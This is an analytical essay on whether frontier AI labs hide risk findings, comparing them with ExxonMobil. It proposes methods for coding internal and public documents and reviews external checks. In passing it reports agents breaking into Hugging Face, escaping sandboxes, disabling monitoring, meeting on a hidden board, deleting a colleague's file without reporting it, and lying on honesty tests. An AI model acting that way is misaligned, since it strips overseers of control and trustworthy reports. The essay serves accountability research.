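Two people who left the labs in the fall of 2026 might have been able to report a gap. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, alleged that senior people there and at other labs express more fear in private than in the press. Soon afterward David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

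Robinson's former job makes Robinson a particularly valuable witness, because whoever leads the writing of safety reports is likely to see both the test results and the drafts, and could know which findings were left out. But a broken culture can mean many things, including rushed work and ignored advice, so the phrase doesn't identify a finding that OpenAI omitted. Coxon's allegation is closer to a claim about a gap, though it concerns how frightened people are rather than what any test showed. People who give up jobs at leading labs are probably sincere, but they may have noticed the conversations that confirmed their worries more than the ones that didn't.

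Other employees have spoken publicly rather than through leaks. The California complaint quotes a statement by current and former OpenAI staff that there is a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They could make this warning where journalists would easily find it, whereas Exxon's scientists wrote their warnings about fossil fuels mostly in memos and specialist journals.

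Some internal records have also become public through litigation. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and OpenAI responded in 2024 by publishing several early emails. In one from January 2016, fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had launched a month earlier with a public promise to share its research for everyone's benefit.

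That email shows a real difference between a private reason and a public one written at nearly the same time. It touches on risk, because Sutskever was responding to an argument that open research could put powerful AI in the hands of careless people. But the email is about publication policy and contains no finding about a model, and in 2016 OpenAI had no model that could have caused a catastrophe.

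In the same case, Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In the memo, he accused chief executive Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues. If the accusation was accurate, it's a reason to check Altman's public statements about safety more carefully, but it can't show that any particular statement was false.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. A coalition of more than 50 labor, charitable and civic organizations argued that the evidence showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Evidence about profit can help establish whether OpenAI had a motive to understate risk, but showing that it did so would require finding its risk assessment and comparing it with its public claim.

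### Evidence that the labs are candid

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications. In an August report, OpenAI disclosed that staff had missed warnings, that agents had read hundreds of the company's secrets and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for the kind of behavior that led to the break-in. The company called the incident a "warning shot". In early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both in his complaint, but a company determined to hide its problems would not have published either.

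These publications are limited evidence of good faith. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI admitted its part, and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Forlini noted that the August report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how much of the behavior the company had encouraged. A company can also disclose one incident while withholding 80 others.

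OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is reassuring about the products, but it also implies that OpenAI had working safeguards that it was not using on some of its most capable models.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed three times out of four at writing the code that serves models to users. Companies rarely publish such figures about products they sell. The figures are weaker evidence of candor about risk, though, because an agent that often fails at research is less likely to speed up AI development dangerously. OpenAI also reported that the success rate had doubled since March,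 which is bad news for anyone worried about that danger.

The labs' leaders have also warned of catastrophe for years. The nonprofits' complaint collects some of these statements:

- In 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at about 25%.
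- Google DeepMind published a paper that listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

It's difficult to accuse Altman of hiding the idea that AI might be dangerous. ExxonMobil, by contrast, spent years buying newspaper ads that stressed the uncertainties in climate science, and its chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate models speculation in 1999.

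But a company can warn about AI in general and still give false comfort about a particular safeguard. "Our test environment is secure" is a claim that someone who runs a server needs to rely on, and it can be checked this year, unlike "This technology could end the world." General alarm may even make specific assurances more convincing, because a company that talks so openly about danger seems likely to be careful. So the leaders' warnings are strong evidence that labs aren't hiding their general worries about AI, but little evidence that their specific assurances are accurate.

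### How well each premise holds

The premise that AI labs have better evidence than the public is well supported, and it is truer of them than of ExxonMobil. Exxon's forecasts were about as accurate as those of independent scientists, who could build their own climate models. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its internal tests or read its logs without permission. OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the public found out because a state official had asked. However, a lab can have evidence without understanding it, which seems to have been true of OpenAI's leaders for much of the summer.

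For containment failures, the private evidence showed greater danger than public documents did. In June 2026, someone reading only public documents could not have known that agents were meeting on a hidden message board inside OpenAI. But for human extinction, or a loss of control too large for anyone to reverse, no internal estimate has come to light that is clearly worse than what senior staff have already published. Evan Hubinger, for example, gave his figure of more than 10% in public.

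There is some evidence of a gap between what labs knew and what they told the public about specific safeguards, but very little evidence of one about AI as a whole. In the best-supported example, a team at OpenAI knew from late May to July 21 that its test environments leaked. Even this example depends on California producing an assurance clear enough to be wrong. Anthropic described its own break-ins too mildly for about six weeks, then corrected the description. Neither case resembles a campaign, and neither company told the public that the underlying risk was doubtful.

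There is the least evidence on whether the labs gained. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, and the commercial motive is obvious. But the labs also have reasons to exaggerate danger, and the break-in harmed OpenAI, which delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. A 1980 Exxon planning document linked climate research to the company's future sales. Comparable evidence from a lab would be a message showing that someone softened a risk statement to protect a launch or a share sale.

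How long a gap lasts also affects what it means. Exxon's managers heard about global warming in 1977, and in 2004 its successor was still running ads that cast doubt on it. The longest delay that OpenAI's own timeline supports is about eight weeks. A short delay is less likely to be a strategy, and it gives a company less time to profit from the gap. It can still matter a great deal because labs release new models every few months, so customers and regulators could make all their decisions about a model before they learn the bad news about it.

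ExxonMobil's later doubts also contradicted a published scientific consensus. There is no such consensus on catastrophic risk from AI, so a lab that calls the risk low may be deceiving people or just disagreeing with them. Incidents can be judged without any consensus about the future of AI, because investigators can check logs and messages to establish whether an agent left its sandbox on a given day and when someone at the lab found out.

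## Coding internal and public documents from an AI lab

A lawsuit or leak could one day give researchers thousands of a lab's internal documents. They could study these using much of the method that Supran and Oreskes used on ExxonMobil, but they would need questions that suit AI. They should also sample the documents at random and use coders who don't know what the study is testing, because critics faulted the ExxonMobil study on both points.

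### How the documents would reach researchers

The internal documents should include test reports, incident records, forecasts, launch reviews and staff messages about the risks of particular models. The public documents should include system cards, safety frameworks, launch posts, advertisements, interviews, testimony and investor filings. Confidential reports to regulators belong in a separate group, since a lab may be more frank with a regulator than with its customers.

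Researchers can collect nearly all the public documents themselves. For the internal ones, they depend on what someone else selects.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public emails, text messages and the private journal of the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But because discovery covers only material relevant to the case, records from a dispute between founders are unlikely to include test results for current models. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that the trial had revisited OpenAI's founding years, and that two weeks of testimony had produced no "smoking-gun document".

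Companies also ask courts to keep documents confidential. In December 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Such conversations can show how a chatbot behaved, but to find a gap, researchers would also need to know what the company's staff had concluded about that behavior, and when.

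State investigators can subpoena documents without waiting for a trial. But the California Attorney General alleges that even the redacted messages OpenAI gave the state were "external communications". If so, researchers would have had nothing to code as internal. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

| Route | Who selects the documents | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Court discovery | Lawyers and the judge, by relevance to the dispute | Many documents on the disputed subject and few on other risks; confidential legal advice is missing |
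| Subpoena | Investigators write the request, and the company searches and redacts | Depends on the wording of the request; the results may stay confidential |
| Leak | An employee or an intruder | Too many alarming documents |
| Voluntary release | The company | Too many reassuring documents |

Researchers should record how each document became public and report results separately for each route. A gap that appears only in leaked documents may come from the leaker's choice of what to release. If the gap also appears in documents the company released in its own defense, the leaker's choices don't explain it.

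Ideally, researchers would code a random sample of the lab's documents. A court or regulator could order the lab to list every document that matches agreed search terms, and researchers could then choose from the list at random. The terms should be neutral, such as a model's internal name, because a search for "dangerous" would mostly find documents by people who were worried.

### What the coders would record

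Coders should give a document one code for each combination of model and risk it discusses, rather than one overall position, as Supran and Oreskes did. A single position would work poorly for a system card of more than 200 pages, which probably contains both warnings and reassurances on almost every subject. With separate codes, the same card might count as acknowledging that a model can escape its sandbox and as playing down the model's usefulness for making weapons.

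Coders also need a rule for copies and drafts. If 40 people reply to a memo, the thread should count as one document, because otherwise a single long argument could dominate the results. Coders should use the final version of each document and keep earlier drafts for a separate study of what changed and why.

Four questions would replace the original ones about whether climate change was real, human-caused, serious and solvable.

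| Question | Acknowledges the risk | Plays down the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger present in current models? | The model has done this, or could do it now | The model cannot do this |
| How severe is it? | It could cause deaths, large losses or damage outside the lab | Any harm would be minor or easy to reverse |
| Do the safeguards work? | They failed, or nobody has tested them | They would stop the danger |
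| Did the lab follow its stated policy? | Staff skipped or weakened a promised step | Staff completed every promised step |

Coders can also mark a document as mixed or as taking no position, and vague praise counts as no position. The word "current" in the first question matters because labs' leaders have warned about future AI for years. If coders counted "AI could end civilization" as acknowledging a danger in this year's model, that general warning could cancel out a false assurance about a particular sandbox.

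Coders should also note how definite each statement is, because a lab could acknowledge a problem in both internal and public documents but give the figures only to its own staff. Supran and Oreskes distinguished between acknowledgments that were explicit with figures, explicit without figures, and implicit. For a lab, the equivalents might be "the model left its sandbox in 12 of 400 runs", "the model sometimes leaves its sandbox", and "we have strengthened the sandbox".

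Researchers can use the same codes to detect when a lab exaggerates a danger in public. The gap is negative if the lab's advertisements acknowledge the danger more often than its internal test reports do.

### Matching documents by model and date

Most of the internal Exxon documents in Supran and Oreskes's study were older than the advertisements used for comparison. The researchers found the same trend when they kept only documents from overlapping years, but few of the internal documents came from those years. A study of an AI lab should be designed from the start to compare internal and public documents from the same years.

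For each public claim, researchers would look for internal documents about the same risk in the same version of the model, written in the 90 days before the claim. A longer window would mix up different models, since labs release new ones every few months. Later documents would count only if the lab was still making the claim, for instance on its website. In that case, researchers should compare the claim with everything staff learned until the lab removed or corrected it.

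Matching internal and public documents by model version is difficult because labs use internal names and test many unfinished versions. Suppose an early version helps testers design a dangerous virus, and the lab then retrains the model and adds a filter. The internal report on the early version and a reassuring system card for the released model could both be accurate. Researchers should therefore match the early report to the released model only if a later document shows that the problem remained.

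If no internal document matches a public claim, coders should list the claim as unmatched rather than pair it with a document about a similar model. A long list of unmatched claims would itself be a finding, because it could mean that the lab gave assurances without testing them or that the relevant documents never became public.

### Excusing doubt that was reasonable

AI has no equivalent of the UN climate panel's dates for deciding which doubts to excuse, and evidence about a new model can change within a week. Researchers could instead excuse a doubt until either staff had confirmed the result by repeating the test or checking the logs, or an outside body had published the same finding about that model. They could then allow two more weeks for the news to spread within the company.

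Under this rule, a lab could call an escape "probably a configuration error" while its engineers were still investigating, but not a month after they had ruled that out. The rule should also allow alarm that was reasonable when a lab expressed it, even if it later proved unfounded.

People who have not seen the lab's documents should set the dates and time limits and publish them before coding starts. Researchers should then report the results with and without the excuses, because this choice made a large difference in the ExxonMobil study.

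### Hiding the source from the coders

Coders who know where a statement comes from may read it differently. In a 2018 experiment, ten people judged whether sentences from Austrian election manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. The researchers attached party names to the sentences at random. Coders rated sentences more positively under the Green Party's name and more negatively under the far-right Freedom Party's. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with four language models. The Freedom Party's name made the models 17 percentage points more likely to call a sentence negative. Unlike the human coders, the models also rated sentences differently under the names of centrist parties.

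Other kinds of label have similar effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with one another when the statements had no named source, but not when the researchers named one. All four agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people.

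An assistant who does no coding should convert every document to plain text, replace the names of companies, people and models with neutral codes, remove the dates, and shuffle the internal and public documents together. Without dates, coders can't judge which doubts were reasonable at the time, so someone else must make that judgment after they finish.

Coders will still recognize many documents by their style, since an advertisement doesn't read like an incident log. After coding each document, they should guess whether it was internal or public. If they nearly always guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that. The researchers can also check whether the documents that coders guessed wrong show the same gap as the rest. Hiring coders who don't know the study's hypothesis would reduce the remaining risk of bias.

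### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, researchers obtain a lab's documents on whether its models can escape their sandboxes. Of the 30 internal documents that take a position, 24 acknowledge the risk and six play it down. Of the 30 matched public documents that take a position, nine acknowledge it and 21 play it down.

The shares are 80% and 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. In all, 33 of the 60 documents acknowledge the risk. If chance alone divided those 33 between the two groups, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 4,700 tries (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0002).

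This simple version of the test ignores the matching. A better version would shuffle the labels "internal" and "public" only among documents about the same model, so that one unusually alarming model could not produce the result by itself. If one worried engineer had written 15 of the internal documents, the evidence would also be much weaker than the p-value suggests.

### How biased the selection would have to be

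Fisher's test cannot show whether a leaker passed on only the alarming memos, but researchers can calculate how selective the leaker would have to be to produce the whole gap between the internal and public documents.

This is easiest with odds, meaning the number of documents that acknowledge the risk divided by the number that play it down. The observed odds are 24 ÷ 6 = 4 for the internal documents and 9 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.43 for the public ones. Suppose that an internal document which acknowledges the risk is *k* times as likely to surface as one that plays it down. The selection multiplies the odds by *k*, so dividing by *k* reverses it:

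true odds = observed odds ÷ *k*

If *k* is 2, the true internal odds are 2, so two-thirds of the lab's internal documents acknowledge the risk. The public documents need no correction if the researchers have collected all of them.

| *k* | True share of internal documents that acknowledge the risk | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 59 |
| 1 (no bias) | 80% | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | 37 |
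| 4 | 50% | 20 |
| 9.3 | 30% | 0 |

The gap disappears only when *k* reaches about 9.3, which is the internal odds divided by the public odds. Whether that much bias is plausible depends on how the documents became public. If an employee leaks half of the alarming memos and one in 20 of the reassuring ones, *k* is 10, which is enough to produce the whole observed gap even if no true gap exists. A court-ordered search for documents containing a model's name should give a *k* much closer to 1. If the company chose the documents, *k* is probably below 1, which would make the true gap larger than the observed one.

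Selection and chance together could also explain the finding. With only 60 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.8 to 31. If *k* were about 2.8, a gap of 29 points would remain, but chance could plausibly explain it. The finding is therefore less secure than the figure of 9.3 implies, and a larger sample would narrow the interval.

Researchers may be able to estimate *k* if they obtain documents by two routes. Suppose some memos leak, and a court later obtains the complete set, with 100 alarming memos and 100 reassuring ones. If 20 of the alarming memos and five of the reassuring ones had leaked, alarming memos were four times as likely to leak, so *k* was 4. That estimate could help researchers interpret leaks about other subjects from the same source, though a different leaker might select memos differently.

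### Using language models as coders

Two people can code 60 documents, or even the 187 in the ExxonMobil study, but they could not read every message in a large lab's files. Researchers would probably use language models for that.

Recent models apply written rules about as consistently as people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took coding tasks from 14 political science papers and gave the same instructions and texts to 13 models and three doctoral students. The students had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed most. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students. The models also agreed less on tasks where the students agreed less.

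Both the people and the models scored below the usual minimum of 0.67. The students had no training or practice, which probably lowered their scores. Unclear instructions also lowered them. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The models tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that divided the students, so several models could code a large collection, and people could then concentrate on the documents where the models differed. For the documents that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous text one way and then the other. In the invented example, suppose four of the 24 internal acknowledgments could be read as playing down the risk, and three of the 21 public documents that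 play it down could be read as acknowledging it. The gap could then be as small as 27 points, with 67% of internal documents and 40% of public ones acknowledging the risk.

Researchers could also get the answer they want by trying different models and instructions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the most capable models they tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. A researcher could have made a nonexistent effect look statistically significant in 94% of cases by choosing a convenient model and wording. Those models are now old, but researchers using newer ones will still be tempted to choose whichever gives the result they want. They should publish their choice of model and exact instructions before they see any results. The errors were most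 common for results near the threshold of significance, so a finding of a 50-point gap would be more reliable than one of a 10-point gap.

### When a model is consistent but measures something else

Running a language model several times to see whether its answers change is an easy check, but it can establish little, as Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) show in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*. They used responses to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 respondents both wrote a text and answered survey questions. A language model scored each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on making AI explainable. The researchers then compared these scores with each respondent's survey answers.

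The model's scores were almost identical across five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. This measure is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between texts rather than between runs. But the scores' correlations with the survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. On safety, the model's score for a text was almost no help in predicting how worried its author claimed to be in the survey.

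One reason is that the model judged whether a text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents said how concerned they were. An organization may write at length about safety because the Commission asked about it. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it examples, but the correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16.

The mismatch also differed by type of respondent. Relative to other respondents, the 38 business associations sounded more worried in their public texts than in the survey, by one point on a standardized scale, while public authorities sounded less worried in their texts. Because the scores are relative, they don't show that businesses exaggerated by a fixed amount. Still, the ExxonMobil comparison would suggest the opposite pattern for businesses. The associations may have wanted to look responsible, or they may have followed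 the conventions of consultation responses, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The survey isn't a perfect measure of belief either. Respondents sent it to the same Commission, and many may have chosen high scores for every concern, which would weaken any correlation. The study also covers only one consultation and one model, Qwen3.5, so its results don't show that language models misread texts in general.

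How much a model's coding can show about a lab depends on which documents it codes. Public documents are direct evidence of what the lab told people, but an internal memo is only indirect evidence of what staff had concluded. A safety team may stress a danger to get a bigger budget, and a product manager may play it down to keep a launch date. Researchers could have a model code both memos with perfect consistency and still be no closer to knowing what either author believed.

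### What people would still have to check

Researchers should not use a lab's own model to code that lab's documents. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable when the story concerned their own maker. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

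This bias may depend on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026), which also used posts that named AI companies, reports that two OpenAI models did not change their forecasts about AI when the post named OpenAI. Researchers can test a model for this bias by giving it the same document with different company names and counting how often it assigns a different code.

Researchers should also separately measure consistency between repeated runs, between different wordings of the instructions, and between different models, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. Repeated runs are the easiest test to pass. When five models coded song lyrics for *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), they agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself across repeated runs.

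None of these checks would reveal a mistake that all the models share, so people have to code some of the documents too. At least two trained coders who have not seen the models' answers should code a random sample of about 100 internal and 100 public documents. If a model gets 10 of 100 documents wrong, its true error rate is probably between 6% and 17%.

The two samples must stay separate because a model may code one kind of writing less accurately than the other. Suppose that half of a lab's internal documents and half of its public ones acknowledge a risk. If a model recognizes 95% of the acknowledgments in blunt memos but only 60% of those in polished public prose, the measured rates would be 47.5% and 30%. This 17.5-point gap would come entirely from the model's errors, and it would appear on every run.

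People should also read a random sample of the files the model marked as irrelevant, because it could miss important ones, as the AI agent that searched Anthropic's logs did.

Researchers also need to compare the codes they assign to internal documents with something other than text. The best evidence would be estimates that staff gave at the time, such as an anonymous company survey in which staff who wrote risk memos also rated the danger from 0 to 5. Interviews and sworn testimony are weaker evidence, because people may remember their doubts differently after an accident. If the codes and the estimates disagree, researchers can still report that the lab's internal and public documents differ, but they should not claim to have measured what its staff believed.

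## Checks that need no internal documents

Outsiders can check some of a lab's public claims without waiting for a lawsuit or a leak. They can compare its promises with what it publishes, compare what it tells different audiences, run new tests on its released models, and survey its staff. These checks are easier than obtaining and classifying thousands of internal documents, but most of them reveal more about what a lab did than about what it knew.

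### Comparing promises with publications

Labs promise in their safety frameworks to publish certain findings. A watchdog can record each promise's exact wording and date, then look for the matching publication whenever the lab releases a model.

The Midas Project did this for OpenAI in September 2026. The promises came from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and defines three risk tiers for each except manipulation. For example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection.

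Forlini reported that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. That law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating in that framework. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, which had become a pressing subject for OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

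OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It never promised to publish the tiers, so not publishing them is weak evidence of a broken promise.

The lack of a loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain, because OpenAI says in the same framework that it currently estimates how likely and severe that risk is. OpenAI might point to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, where it reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in realistic workplace tests. That comparison shows progress, but a reader can't tell from it whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

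The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February had also depended on how OpenAI's framework was worded. According to Fortune, OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report for that model. If a company clarifies a promise only when it needs to, it will usually choose the interpretation that suits it.

Promises with numbers leave less room for interpretation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in August 2025 xAI pledged not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

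Outsiders can see that a lab hasn't published an evaluation, but not whether it ran one or what it found. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Gallagher writes, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had carried out further evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. If so, Google didn't make those findings public. OpenAI's system card for Astra lacks a section on loss of control. OpenAI may have assessed the model for this risk and been reassured, assessed it and been alarmed, or not assessed it at all.

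Systematic ratings show how many promises there are to check. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for every score they gave the twelve companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Other ratings cover more than the frameworks, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators of companies' safety practices.

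The promise check needs to be paired with ratings, because a lab that promises little can easily keep its promises. A lab can also withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Gallagher notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. The change may have been reasonable, but a watchdog that compares Anthropic's conduct only with the current version of its commitments will find no violation. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. Watchdogs should therefore archive every version and judge each release by the version in force that day.

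### Comparing what companies tell different audiences

For this check, researchers choose one risk and one period, then compare what a company tells investors with what it tells customers, legislators or the press. Annual filings are a convenient starting point because thousands of companies write them in similar formats and can face legal action for false statements in them.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 US companies for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They also closely read 444 risk statements from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects, and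 many statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

A keyword search can count warnings but can't measure how informative they are. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure this by using a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Passages that could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", counted as boilerplate. A substantive passage had to describe a specific mechanism and a concrete response, such as a budget for bringing three systems into line with a new law by a certain date.

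In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but Jaworski and Sutton classified only 4.3% as substantive on the subject. The second figure is probably a little low, because they gave each report the grade that most of its risk passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones would count as vague. When the researchers compared the model's labels with a human reader's on 474 passages, 18% of the passages the model had labeled as AI risks were false alarms. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a tenfold difference.

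In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond annual reports. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and coded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed every result. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, they estimated that 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

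Of the companies in the study that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The study covered only publicly traded companies, so it didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

If these documents don't mention a risk, that doesn't show the company is unaware of it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without managing it.

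Boilerplate warnings are also weak evidence that a company knows of a problem, because companies are likely to print them whether or not they have found one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have found a serious flaw in their AI systems. If 90% of those companies and 80% of the others print a general warning about AI, there will be 820 warnings, 180 of them from companies that know of a flaw. A general warning therefore raises the chance that a company knows of a flaw only slightly, from 20% to 22%. Suppose also that 30% of the companies with a known flaw describe a specific failure, and 2% of the others do so as a precaution. There will be 76 such descriptions, 60 of them from companies that know of a flaw, so a specific description raises the chance to 79%.

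Real filings fit the first case better. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of companies mentioned AI in the section on risks but not in the section describing their business, which means many were warning about a technology that apparently wasn't central to their work. The timing also fits, since the share of UK reports that mentioned AI risk tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. It's more likely that companies' lawyers and directors had all begun to read about AI than that hundreds of companies made worrying discoveries in the same year. Jaworski and Sutton found only seven reports in the whole collection that described a specific harm AI had already caused.

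A study of frontier labs would need to compare what one company told two audiences about the same risk, which none of the three teams did. OpenAI offers a small example. On September 14, 2026, the day Fortune reported the Midas Project's complaint, Sam Altman publicly called for government help in arranging an international slowdown of AI development. The system card for OpenAI's newest model had no section on loss of control. The two don't contradict each other, but the public was hearing more about the danger of AI in general than customers could read about the danger of this model.

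Researchers could make a fuller comparison using Anthropic's share-sale filing. They could take each specific risk it describes to investors and look for the same risk in launch posts and system cards from that autumn. This comparison would not detect a lab that gave investors and the public the same false reassurance.

### Testing the models again

Outsiders can also test a released model and compare the result with the developer's figure. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

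Cheating here includes more than tampering with the scoring program. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating differently in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The agent that deleted the file might not count as cheating unless its instructions had put the file off limits. The institute uses a language model to look for cheating in the record of each run, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Two testers could therefore report quite different cheating rates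 for the same agent without either making a mistake.

Developers' own figures differ in further ways, as these results for OpenAI's Astra models show.

| Tester and model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of requests the model refused when testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks | 91.5% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons | 1.4% |
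| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on biological weapons | 2.9% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks | 0.8% |

If the model refused 91.5% of requests, it failed to refuse 8.5%. That figure can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's 1.4% to show that OpenAI made its model look worse than it is, because the two cover different dangers and different versions of the model. The model can also fail to refuse without giving useful help, and OpenAI relies on separate filters as well as the model's own refusals.

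The number of attempts matters as much as the subject. If each attempt has an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

A developer could report the first number and a critic the second, and both would be right about the same safeguards.

None of these results contradicts a developer's published figure, because no two of them measure the same thing. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra gets around controls less often than its predecessor loosely agrees with the low cheating rate Gray Swan found for a later version. To test the claim properly, an outsider would need to use the same model version, safeguards, tools, definition of failure and number of attempts as OpenAI.

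Scores from an exactly repeated test may be inflated, though, because a developer can train a model on tests it has seen. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent this, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair. A good compromise is for the developer to publish its method in enough detail that a tester can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

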